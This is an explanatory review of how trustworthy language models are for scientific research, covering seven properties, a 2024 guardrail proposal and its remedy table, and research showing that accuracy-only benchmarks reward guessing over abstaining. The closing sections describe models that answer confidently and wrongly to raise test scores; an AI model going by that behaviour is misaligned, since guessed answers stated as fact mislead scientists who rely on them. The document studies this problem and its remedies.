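# Trustworthiness of Language Models in Scientific Research: Verification, Uncertainty, Attribution, Consistency, Hallucination, Contextualisation and Time Sensitivity

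## The seven properties and how each is defined

Language models learn from large collections of writing to predict text, and they answer questions by generating likely continuations. Scientists also use them to find papers, summarise results and propose findings. A wrong answer can end up in a grant application, a clinical guideline or another paper. Seven properties bear on whether a scientist can rely on a model's answer: hallucination, attribution, verification, uncertainty identification, consistency, contextualisation and time sensitivity. The list follows *Challenges in Guardrailing Large Language Models for Science* (Pantha, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2024), which also covers fairness, safety and privacy.

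### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the aim of the whole exercise as estimating the probability of a sequence, which is the product of the single steps:

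p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The system draws the next word at random from this distribution, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" comes up nearly nine times in ten, and at 2, only about half the time.

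This procedure does not check whether the sentence is true. True statements are often likely continuations because the training text contains many of them, which is why the models are useful. But a model can write "lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg" or "lowered blood pressure by 16 mmHg" with the same fluency. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) describes experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

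A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) lists five models in use in 2026, with stated cutoffs from mid-2024 to early 2025. By September 2026, even the model with the latest cutoff lacked more than a year and a half of published science.

A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and looked for the date after which their answers became sharply worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023. OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and the model gave September 2021 when asked.

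Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation ("retrieval"), in which software fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model answers from them. Retrieval can supply papers newer than the model's training cutoff, but the model still writes its answer one token at a time and can misreport what the software fetched.

### An invented drug trial

Suppose that a company makes an imaginary blood-pressure drug called velorastat. In 2021 Okafor and colleagues, who are equally imaginary, published the only trial of it. For 12 weeks, 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure took velorastat or a placebo, and systolic pressure fell 9 mmHg further in the velorastat group. In 2024 the team discovered that one clinic had used faulty cuffs and published a correction, which lowered the difference to 6 mmHg. A scientist now asks a language model how well the drug works, and gets this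 answer:

> In a 12-week trial in 412 adults aged 40 to 65 with high blood pressure, velorastat lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10 mmHg (Okafor et al., 2021; corrected 2024).

The system gives the answer a confidence score of 90%, and nine in ten of its answers with that score are right. The scientist opens the correction and finds the figure there. The model gives the same result when asked again in different words. This answer has no fault under any of the seven headings, but small changes are enough to introduce one.

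### Hallucination

A hallucination is output stated as fact that is false or not supported by the source given to the model. For example, a model hallucinates if it writes 16 mmHg when the correct figure is 6 mmHg. To check for hallucinations, a reader splits the answer into separate claims (the length of the trial, the number of people, their ages, the size of the effect) and looks up each one.

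*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination formally. An answer y contains a set of claims C(y). A truth function T marks each claim as true, false or unknown, given a reference world W and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. The answer counts as a hallucination with respect to W and P if T marks at least one claim in C(y) as false. The verdict therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of W.

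Their opening example shows how much depends on that choice. The prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in general question answering might not, because it is true.

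The same thing can happen with velorastat if the scientist pastes in the original 2021 abstract and asks what it reports. The answer "9 mmHg" is faithful to the abstract but false about the drug, and giving the correct figure, 6 mmHg, would misreport the abstract. Pantha and colleagues call errors about the world open-domain hallucinations and departures from a supplied text closed-domain ones. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the terms factuality and faithfulness for a similar split. Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has actually reduced, which we can't tell without knowing the reference the outputs were checked against.

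Evaluators also disagree about claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The formal definition allows such a claim to be "unknown", which is not a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators mark any statement that the supplied document doesn't support, so a correct statement can count as a hallucination.

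*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. It treats correctness about the world as a separate problem, factuality, for the practical reason that the remedies differ. Having a model decline to answer when unsure reduces hallucination but gives it no new information, whereas retrieval does.

### Attribution

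Attribution links a claim to the work it comes from. The link is sound if the work exists, supports the claim and deserves the credit. The velorastat answer can fail on any of these conditions. The model may cite a paper by Okafor that no journal published, or a real paper about velorastat in rats, which contains no blood-pressure result in people. Both citations also violate other properties, because they are false about what the literature contains. Or the model may cite a 2025 review article that repeats Okafor's corrected figure. The review exists and contains the figure, but somebody else ran the trial, so only attribution fails.

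A search of a publisher's database shows within seconds whether a paper exists, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a simple test of support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The reader puts "According to P" in front of the sentence, where P is the cited passage, and asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result at the time in question. For example, "According to the 2024 correction, velorastat lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo" passes, but the same sentence with 16 mmHg fails.

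A false sentence can pass this test if its source contains the same error, as "9 mmHg" does against the 2021 paper. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. The test also doesn't check whether credit goes to the right work, so a citation to the review article would pass. Pantha and colleagues give credit more weight because they are concerned with plagiarism as well as error.

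Where a statement "comes from" can mean two things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes documents that support a statement, whether or not the model trained on them, from the training documents that led the model to produce it. Scientific references are of the first kind. A model that answers without retrieval generates a reference token by token, like the rest of the sentence, so the reference doesn't show where the model got the information.

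### Verification

Verification means checking an output against something independent of the model, such as a source, a calculation, a proof checker or an expert. Suppose the model gives the same correct velorastat figure, but the scientist asks it whether it is sure instead of opening the correction. If the model replies that it is, the figure is still unverified, because the only check came from the model itself.

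A useful check would come out differently if the answer were wrong. A second reply from the same model would often repeat the error, because it draws on the same training data, while reading the correction to the 2021 paper would reveal it. But a check also depends on the source used, and a scientist who finds the paper without its correction will wrongly confirm 9 mmHg.

Pantha and colleagues define the property slightly differently, as ensuring that an output *can* be verified against established sources. This is a reasonable requirement, and a precise citation largely meets it, but the reader still has to do the checking and may do it badly. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) measured how confident people were in their verdicts on claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without help, their confidence was low. With retrieved passages or a model's explanations, it averaged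 above 0.6 even when the verdict was wrong, and retrieved passages made people more confident than explanations alone did.

### Uncertainty identification

Uncertainty identification means estimating and reporting how likely an output is to be wrong. A system can fail at this while giving the same correct sentence about velorastat as before, if it attaches a score of 99% when only 90% of the answers with that score are right.

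Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and the share of answers given with that confidence that are correct. Miscalibration can't be seen in a single answer, so testing for it requires collecting many answers with the same confidence score and counting how many are correct. Researchers do not agree on what the score should measure, and Agnimo and colleagues note that uncertainty in language generation has no universally accepted formal definition.

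The confidence interval of 2 to 10 mmHg describes the trial's uncertainty about the drug's effect, not the language model's uncertainty. A model may have very high confidence, correctly, that Okafor reported a wide interval, and low confidence in a finding that specialists settled decades ago.

Statisticians make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something and can shrink with more information, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from data that are unclear in themselves. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that the published definitions of the two contradict one another. They also cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates measured nearly the same thing. An uncertainty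 figure of 30% on its own therefore gives a scientist little help in deciding whether to look for a better source or accept that the evidence is thin.

The uncertainty of the science is better treated as another fact for the model to report. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether models can do this, using statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports, which label findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to restore them. The best model without web search got 48.7% right, compared with 36.2% for three non-experts. With search, the best score was 89.3%. A search can turn up the experts' own text, including the label, so the higher score probably reflects looking up a judgement more than forming one, which is not a drawback for a scientist who wants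 to know what experts think.

Medicine has similar grades for the strength of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade clinical claims on a four-level scale, and their stated grades were no better than chance. Strong evidence also does not guarantee that a claim is true. The claims include 395 once-standard medical practices that randomised trials later overturned.

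### Consistency

A consistent model gives compatible answers when someone repeats or rewords a question, and consistency between models means that another model's answer agrees too. Suppose the scientist comes back the next day, asks how velorastat compares with placebo, and gets 11 mmHg, which conflicts with the first answer. The first answer is no less accurate than before, because the inconsistency is a property of the two answers together.

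To test consistency, a researcher asks a model the same question several times in fresh conversations, then in different words, and compares the facts in the answers rather than the phrasing. *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and found no commonly agreed definition, but two of the forms it describes are easy to apply. Semantic consistency requires the same answer to questions that mean the same: f(X) = f(Y) if X and Y are equivalent. Negational consistency requires opposite answers to opposite statements, so a model that agrees that a drug beat placebo should reject the statement that it did not. The review also warns that repeated sampling at a high temperature can exaggerate inconsistency, because it makes the model produce tokens it normally would not.

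Rewording a question can expose faults that repeating it misses. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on questions that a model answers correctly as originally worded but incorrectly when paraphrased. In such cases the model may well hold the relevant fact, but small changes in wording lead it to give a wrong answer.

Two incompatible answers cannot both be true, so when a model is inconsistent, at least one of its answers is nearly always false, though the inconsistency does not show which one. The closest thing to inconsistency without a false answer is a model that answers one wording of the question and declines to answer another. Consistency does not make an answer true, since a model can give the same wrong answer, such as 9 mmHg, every time.

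### Contextualisation

Contextualisation means stating a finding together with the population, conditions, field and competing evidence that limit where it holds. The velorastat answer fails on this property if it is shortened to "In a trial, velorastat lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo", with the same citation. That sentence is true and Okafor's correction supports it, but a doctor treating an 82-year-old cannot tell from it that the trial included nobody over 65 or that it stopped after 12 weeks.

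A reader can test for this by going through the study's methods (who took part, for how long, under what conditions, compared with what) and asking whether knowing each limit would change how someone who had only the answer would act. This requires judgement, because one sentence cannot hold every detail of a trial and which details matter depends on who is asking. For example, an answer can leave out the clinic's opening hours but probably not the participants' age range.

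Pantha and colleagues extend contextualisation to the circumstances of the person asking, including their region and level of expertise. Their example is farming advice that suits a temperate climate but not an arid one. Under their definition, a model should also acknowledge when studies conflict, without presenting a weak study as equal to a strong one.

Omitting context can make a statement false. "Velorastat lowers systolic pressure by 6 mmHg" doesn't mention the trial, so it becomes a claim about everyone who takes the drug, which the citation no longer supports.

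### Time sensitivity

A time-sensitive answer reflects the state of knowledge at the date that matters, including revisions and retractions. The velorastat answer fails if it gives 9 mmHg and cites the 2021 paper without the correction. To test for this, the reader chooses the date that matters and looks for anything that changed the answer before it. That date can be in the past, so a historian who asks what doctors believed about the drug in 2022 should get 9 mmHg.

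Whether an outdated answer is also a hallucination depends on the definition. On the broad definition it is, because the answer is now false. Bang and colleagues call such an answer a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination, because it matches the training data. In their example, a model with a cutoff of September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, after the Paris games have taken place.

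Models give little warning when their answers are outdated. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether workers with blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL needed any intervention, it relied on older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt. The European Union had made 15 µg/dL its biological limit in February 2024.

A later cutoff does not fully solve the problem. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 could give correct information about the reform, but 14 of those gave the new province alone for at most 11% of questions about old addresses when the question had no date. Adding a date to the question raised the share to as much as 100%. Putting the date in the system prompt, the instructions that a provider places before the conversation, worked less well. With step-by-step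 reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% or more of the addresses. Scientists who need current findings therefore have good reason to put the date in the question itself.

### Why the properties overlap

The seven terms name different kinds of things. Hallucination is a fault in the output, and verification is an activity that somebody carries out on the output. Attribution is a link between a claim and a work. Consistency is a relation between outputs, and uncertainty identification depends on how stated scores relate to the truth. Contextualisation and time sensitivity concern the scope of a claim, meaning the people, conditions and dates for which it holds.

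The properties therefore overlap. Some of them depend on how a claim relates to something else, such as a source or an earlier answer, and changing the claim can break that relation even if the other side stays the same. When the model writes 16 mmHg instead of 6, the sentence becomes false, the citation no longer supports it, and the answer contradicts the one from the day before. If such slips are common, the 90% score is also too high. Adding up the failures under each property would then count one wrong digit four times.

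One measurement is not a reliable substitute for another. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty with the hallucinations in its answers, on four tasks and three models. The association was often weak and varied widely across tasks and models. The models were small and fairly old, but the comparison was direct.

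## A 2024 proposal that matches remedies to properties

People building systems for scientists need to know which techniques improve which property. In November 2024, Pantha and colleagues, at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, proposed an answer. They group the seven properties under trustworthiness, rank them by how much work they need, and match them to remedies in a large table. The paper reports no experiments, so the table shows only which remedies they expect to work.

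### Why general guardrails do not suffice

A guardrail is a mechanism inside or around a model that checks or constrains its inputs or outputs. Many existing guardrails deal with toxic language, private data or illegal content. Llama Guard, for example, is a model that sorts outputs into categories chosen by the user. A filter for harmful content is not designed to stop the claim that velorastat lowers blood pressure by 16 mmHg. In a later lecture, *Agents for Earth Science* (Ramasubramanian, 2026), the second author similarly said that an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can be polite while inventing physical constants or reporting results in the wrong units.

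According to Pantha and colleagues, bias also takes a different form in science. A model that answers scientific questions may favour a dominant hypothesis or repeat the literature's preference for positive results. General filters check for stereotypes about gender, race or culture, so they will not detect these biases.

### How much adaptation each property needs

The ranking has three levels and describes how far existing guardrails must change before scientists can use them:

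- Verification, uncertainty identification and consistency need little adaptation.
- Attribution and hallucination need significant refinement.
- Contextualisation and time sensitivity need major development, because guardrails for them are immature or do not exist.

The argument for the last group is that general-purpose applications rarely face these problems. According to Pantha and colleagues, a model can fail at contextualisation by overgeneralising, drawing on one discipline when the question needs several, ignoring local conditions or being too optimistic. Their main worry about time sensitivity is that a model presents outdated findings with full confidence.

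The paper gives no measurements or explicit criteria for the ranking, and parts of the ranking seem to conflict with the rest of the text. The paper first lists consistency among the challenges that general guardrails may not meet, then places it in the group that needs the least work. It also reproduces a comparison of six general guardrail systems from a survey by Dong and colleagues. Only three of the six handle uncertainty, and none handles robustness (resistance to misleading or hostile inputs), yet both properties are in the "little adaptation" group. Agnimo and colleagues found a weak association between uncertainty estimates and hallucinations, which is another reason to doubt that uncertainty identification is nearly ready for science.

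### White-box, gray-box and black-box remedies

Pantha and colleagues sort remedies by how much access to the model they require. They took their terms for these categories from Dong and colleagues, who used them to describe attacks on models.

A white-box remedy changes the model itself. The usual example is fine-tuning, in which developers change a model's internal parameters by training it further on chosen material. A model fine-tuned on corrected trial reports might give velorastat's effect as 6 mmHg instead of 9. Fine-tuning offers the most control, but it requires expertise, computing power and good data, and it has to be repeated to include corrections published later.

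Black-box remedies work on a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. In external fact-checking, for example, separate software compares "9 mmHg" with a database of trials and flags the mismatch. This approach is cheaper and works with commercial models whose parameters are secret. However, the check slows the system down, and its reliability depends on the quality of the database.

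Gray-box remedies combine internal and external measures. Pantha and colleagues include retrieval, which could supply the 2024 correction, and human review in this group. The category is loose, because developers often add retrieval without changing the model's parameters, and a scientist can review an answer without any access to the model.

### The table

The full table has 25 remedies, 23 of which have a mark for at least one of the seven properties. The version below keeps 11 of them and lists the properties in ranking order. Among the remedies, adversarial training exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system obeys a stated rule. An ensemble combines several models or techniques, and semi-supervised learning trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled data.

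| Remedy | Type | Verification | Uncertainty | Consistency | Attribution | Hallucination | Contextualisation | Time sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adaptation needed* | | *little* | *little* | *little* | *refinement* | *refinement* | *major* | *major* |
| Fine-tuning | White | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Adversarial training | White | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Confidence scoring | White | | ✓ | | | | | |
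| Formal verification | White | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Retrieval | Gray | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Ensembles | Gray | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Human review | Gray | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Semi-supervised learning | Gray | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| External fact-checking | Black | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | |
| Rule-based post-processing | Black | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Output filtering | Black | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
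| *Marks in the full table* | | *10* | *7* | *10* | *8* | *14* | *7* | *7* |

Most of the retrieval row makes sense. A fetched paper can supply newer facts, details about the participants and a real source to cite. Fetching it doesn't make a model better at estimating its own errors or more likely to give the same answer twice. The blank for verification is harder to defend, since the fetched paper is what a reader needs to check the answer. The external fact-checking row is marked for verification, and one of the two papers cited there is the 2020 paper that also supports the retrieval row.

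The ensemble marks also have a plausible mechanism behind them. If five models give five different figures for velorastat, the disagreement is a warning, and a majority answer should vary less than any one model's answer.

Pantha and colleagues mark human review as a remedy for every property except uncertainty. They don't explain the exception, but a reasonable explanation is that a reviewer reads one answer at a time, and miscalibration shows only across many. They mark the same six properties for rule-based post-processing, in which software applies fixed rules to the output. This overstates what rules can do for contextualisation. A rule can require every answer about a trial to state the participants' ages, but it can't work out which missing detail would matter to the doctor of an 82-year-old.

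The marks for contextualisation and time sensitivity are identical in all 25 rows, so the table doesn't help in choosing a remedy for one rather than the other. Yet a model can easily have one property without the other. For example, a model that retrieves the velorastat correction will have the current figure but may still leave out that nobody in the trial was over 65.

No single remedy in the table covers all seven properties. If the table's matches are right, combining retrieval, ensembles and external fact-checking would cover them all, and so would combining human review with confidence scoring.

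### What the marks rest on

Each mark in the original is a citation, so readers can look up the support for it. Some citations fit well. The citation for confidence scoring is a study of how well language models' confidence matches their accuracy in answering questions, and the retrieval row cites the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation by that name.

Adversarial training's marks for verification, uncertainty and hallucination rest on two papers, neither of which tests whether a model's statements are true. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) reduce bias in a predictor by training it against a second model, which is trained to infer a protected trait, such as a person's sex, from the predictions. Carlini and colleagues (2019) measure how readily neural networks memorise rare strings in their training data, such as card numbers.

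Similar problems affect other rows:

- Custom loss functions, which change the quantity that training tries to minimise, have marks for consistency and hallucination. The only citation is the debiasing paper by Zhang and colleagues.
- All six marks for human review cite work in which people compared video clips to train software to play Atari games and move simulated robots. No expert reviewed a scientific claim.
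- Semi-supervised learning has marks for attribution and hallucination on the basis of two papers about image recognition.
- Tools that explain a model's output have marks for verification and uncertainty, but the citation is to a method for editing a model's knowledge. Two actual explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, appear elsewhere in the paper.

Together with adversarial training, these rows account for 15 of the 63 marks for the seven properties. External fact-checking also has a partial mismatch, because its other citation, SelfCheckGPT, compares several answers from the same model and uses no outside source.

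A few entries also conflict with one another or with the text. Pantha and colleagues write that changes to a model's architecture can help with uncertainty, but the corresponding cell in their table is blank. Their rows for "knowledge base integration" and "external knowledge integration" cite the same paper, but only the first has a mark for attribution.

A mark can be correct even if its citation is bad. An expert who reads an answer can catch an invented reference, regardless of any results on Atari. But for these cells, the reader can judge the marks only by how plausible the mechanism is.

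### Using the table as a set of hypotheses

The table is more useful as a list of predictions than as a guide to what works. It compares remedies across all seven properties, whereas a developer who tests retrieval might measure only hallucination, not consistency. If the blanks in the table are right, a team that adds retrieval should not expect better-calibrated confidence scores and needs another remedy for calibration.

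A row is simple to test in principle. For retrieval, a researcher would put the same questions to the same model with and without it, then score both sets of answers on every property. According to the table, retrieval should improve attribution, contextualisation and time sensitivity, reduce hallucinations, and change the other properties little. If consistency also rose, the table would be wrong to leave that cell blank.

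Such a test would also have to record the size of each effect and any harm, neither of which the table can show. A tick could stand for a large improvement or a trivial one. Retrieval could also turn a right answer into a wrong one, for example if a model has learned the corrected velorastat figure but the software fetches only the 2021 paper.

Systems with several guardrails are also difficult to evaluate. Das Antar, Huan and Banovic point out in *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* that the usual comparison of a system with and without guardrails gives little insight into what the guardrails contribute. They propose a method for evaluating that contribution, but it is designed for guardrails that moderate content, a task quite different from checking scientific claims.

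### What has happened since

Nobody appears to have published a test of the table. The benchmark SciTrust 2.0 compares models on several aspects of trustworthiness, not the effect of remedies. The NASA group has moved on to building systems, and one of its evaluations is fairly relevant to the subject.

*Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian, 2026) describes a process for designing scientific agents. Two of the three also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Scientists, developers and helper models write down an agent's tasks, tools, guardrails and reasoning rules before anyone writes its prompt. The team used the process to build an agent that searches NASA's catalogue of Earth science datasets, and compared it with a simpler agent that had the same model and search tool.

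On 621 machine-generated questions, each with one right dataset, the CARE agent ranked that dataset first 71.7% of the time, against 69.1% for the simpler agent. On 43 questions written by experts, the CARE agent's top five results contained an average of 27.2% of the right datasets, against 20.2% for the simpler agent. The simpler agent did better on the top result alone, with 9.7% against 7.8%. There were so few expert questions that a handful of searches could account for either difference. The guardrails were only one part of the design, so the results do not show what they contributed. Finding datasets is also not one of the seven properties.

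The group's current guardrails are closer to the 2024 proposal. Ramasubramanian describes four layers, all of which check inputs or outputs from outside the model:

- **Granite Guardian**, from IBM, screens for harmful content and for attempts to get around the safety rules.
- **Risk Agent**, also from IBM, has a language model write a fresh list of criteria for each answer and judge the answer against them. It looks for hallucination, missing attribution, overgeneralisation, false certainty and inconsistency.
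- **FactReasoner**, from IBM as well, splits an answer into claims, retrieves evidence and estimates the probability that the evidence supports each one.
- **GeoGuard**, the group's own tool, checks claims about events such as floods and storms against data from weather stations, satellites and other sources.

In one worked example, an answer states that Hurricane Harvey flooded the entire Texas coastline and severely damaged every county. The Risk Agent fails the answer for overgeneralisation and false certainty but passes it on hallucination, because the storm and the flooding were real. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the false claim about every county would also be a hallucination.

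FactReasoner can report that evidence is divided. In an illustration with made-up probabilities, the claim that Harvey was the costliest hurricane in American history gets about 0.5, because sources list it as tied with Katrina. GeoGuard is closest to verification as defined earlier, because its evidence comes from instruments rather than a model's output. In the lecture's example, it flags a report of 80 mph winds during Hurricane Beryl because station measurements don't match it. This check can still mislead, because a storm's strongest winds may miss every station.

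These examples show how the checks operate, but not how often they are right. The design also differs from the 2024 table in places. The Risk Agent is closest to the table's output filtering row, which is marked only for consistency and hallucination, but it also checks attribution and expressions of uncertainty. None of the four layers has a listed check for time sensitivity, which Pantha and colleagues ranked among the properties most in need of development.

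## Hallucination: test scoring that rewards guessing

The remedies in Pantha and colleagues' table act on a model or its outputs. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the tests developers use to compare models are part of the problem. Most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Their revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, was published in *Nature* in April 2026 and adds an experiment on four leading models. Both versions also explain why models make false statements.

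### Why training on true text still produces errors

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits a model to a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will produce some false statements even if that text contains none. They show that a pretrained model that often fails to classify statements correctly as valid or invalid must also often generate false ones.

Any language model can serve as a classifier. The classifier takes the probability that the model gives to a statement and compares it with a cut-off of 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. It accepts statements above the cut-off and rejects the rest. Half of its test consists of true statements from the same distribution as the training text, and half of randomly chosen false ones. The theorem then says:

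generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in real text. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Suppose the training text doesn't give a woman's birthday, so the model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date. One date is true and 364 are false. The cut-off is 1/364, and every date falls just below it, so the classifier labels them all false. This is wrong for the true half of the test, so its error rate is 1/2. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. According to the theorem, the model must be wrong at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 of the time, or about 99.7%. A random guess among the 365 dates is wrong about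 as often.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if the text states them. Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many such facts the text lacks. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once mainly indicates how many the text lacks, and the model may have memorised the ones that do appear.

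Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. The newer theorem subtracts correction terms from the 20%. These terms total about one percentage point with a billion training examples and a δ of zero.

Many scientific results, such as that of the single velorastat trial, are like birthdays in that they appear in one paper and nobody could work them out from other text. However, the theory does not explain every error. Models are known for inventing references to published papers, even though such references usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database.

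### A scoring rule that makes abstention worthwhile

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it more helpful and accurate, and they use tests to compare versions. If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, a model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including the science questions of GPQA, and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

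Their proposal is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that has a probability c of being right can expect to score:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t.

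With t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 40% sure expects −0.2 and should not. With t = 0.9, an error costs 9 points. Even 80% confidence is then too low, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, whereas 95% confidence gives 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. (The 2025 version lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip. The formula gives 3, and the 2026 version uses 3.)

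Two hypothetical models, Careful and Bold, have the same knowledge and take the same 100-question test. Each answers the same 60 questions, getting 57 right and 3 wrong. Careful declines to answer the other 40, while Bold guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Scoring | Cost of an error | Careful | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0 | 57 | 67 |
| t = 0.2 | 0.25 | 56.25 | 58.75 |
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 54 | 34 |
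| t = 0.9 | 9 | 30 | −230 |

Bold's extra guesses are right 25% of the time, so they raise its score only when t is below 0.25. At t = 0.2, Bold should win, because the tester has said that errors matter little.

### Models that abstain at different rates

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. With t = 0.5, the scores per 100 questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for the newer model, both lower than the 0 a model would get by declining every question.

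For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The table gives the results when the questions included no information about scoring. Each model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty per wrong answer.

| Model | Right: before → after | Wrong: before → after |
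|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank all four models lower for using it.

The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised every model's score, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 points per question. The remedy raised the scores further. It also helped when the stated penalty was zero, although in that case the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the remedy. They had been told the penalty and still answered too often, so stating the rule clearly is not enough for a model that overestimates its own accuracy.

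### Current results on a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in about March 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in about September. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the harder set in early December 2026, with a score of 67 and 79% of answers right, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore got about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% were partial answers or abstentions.

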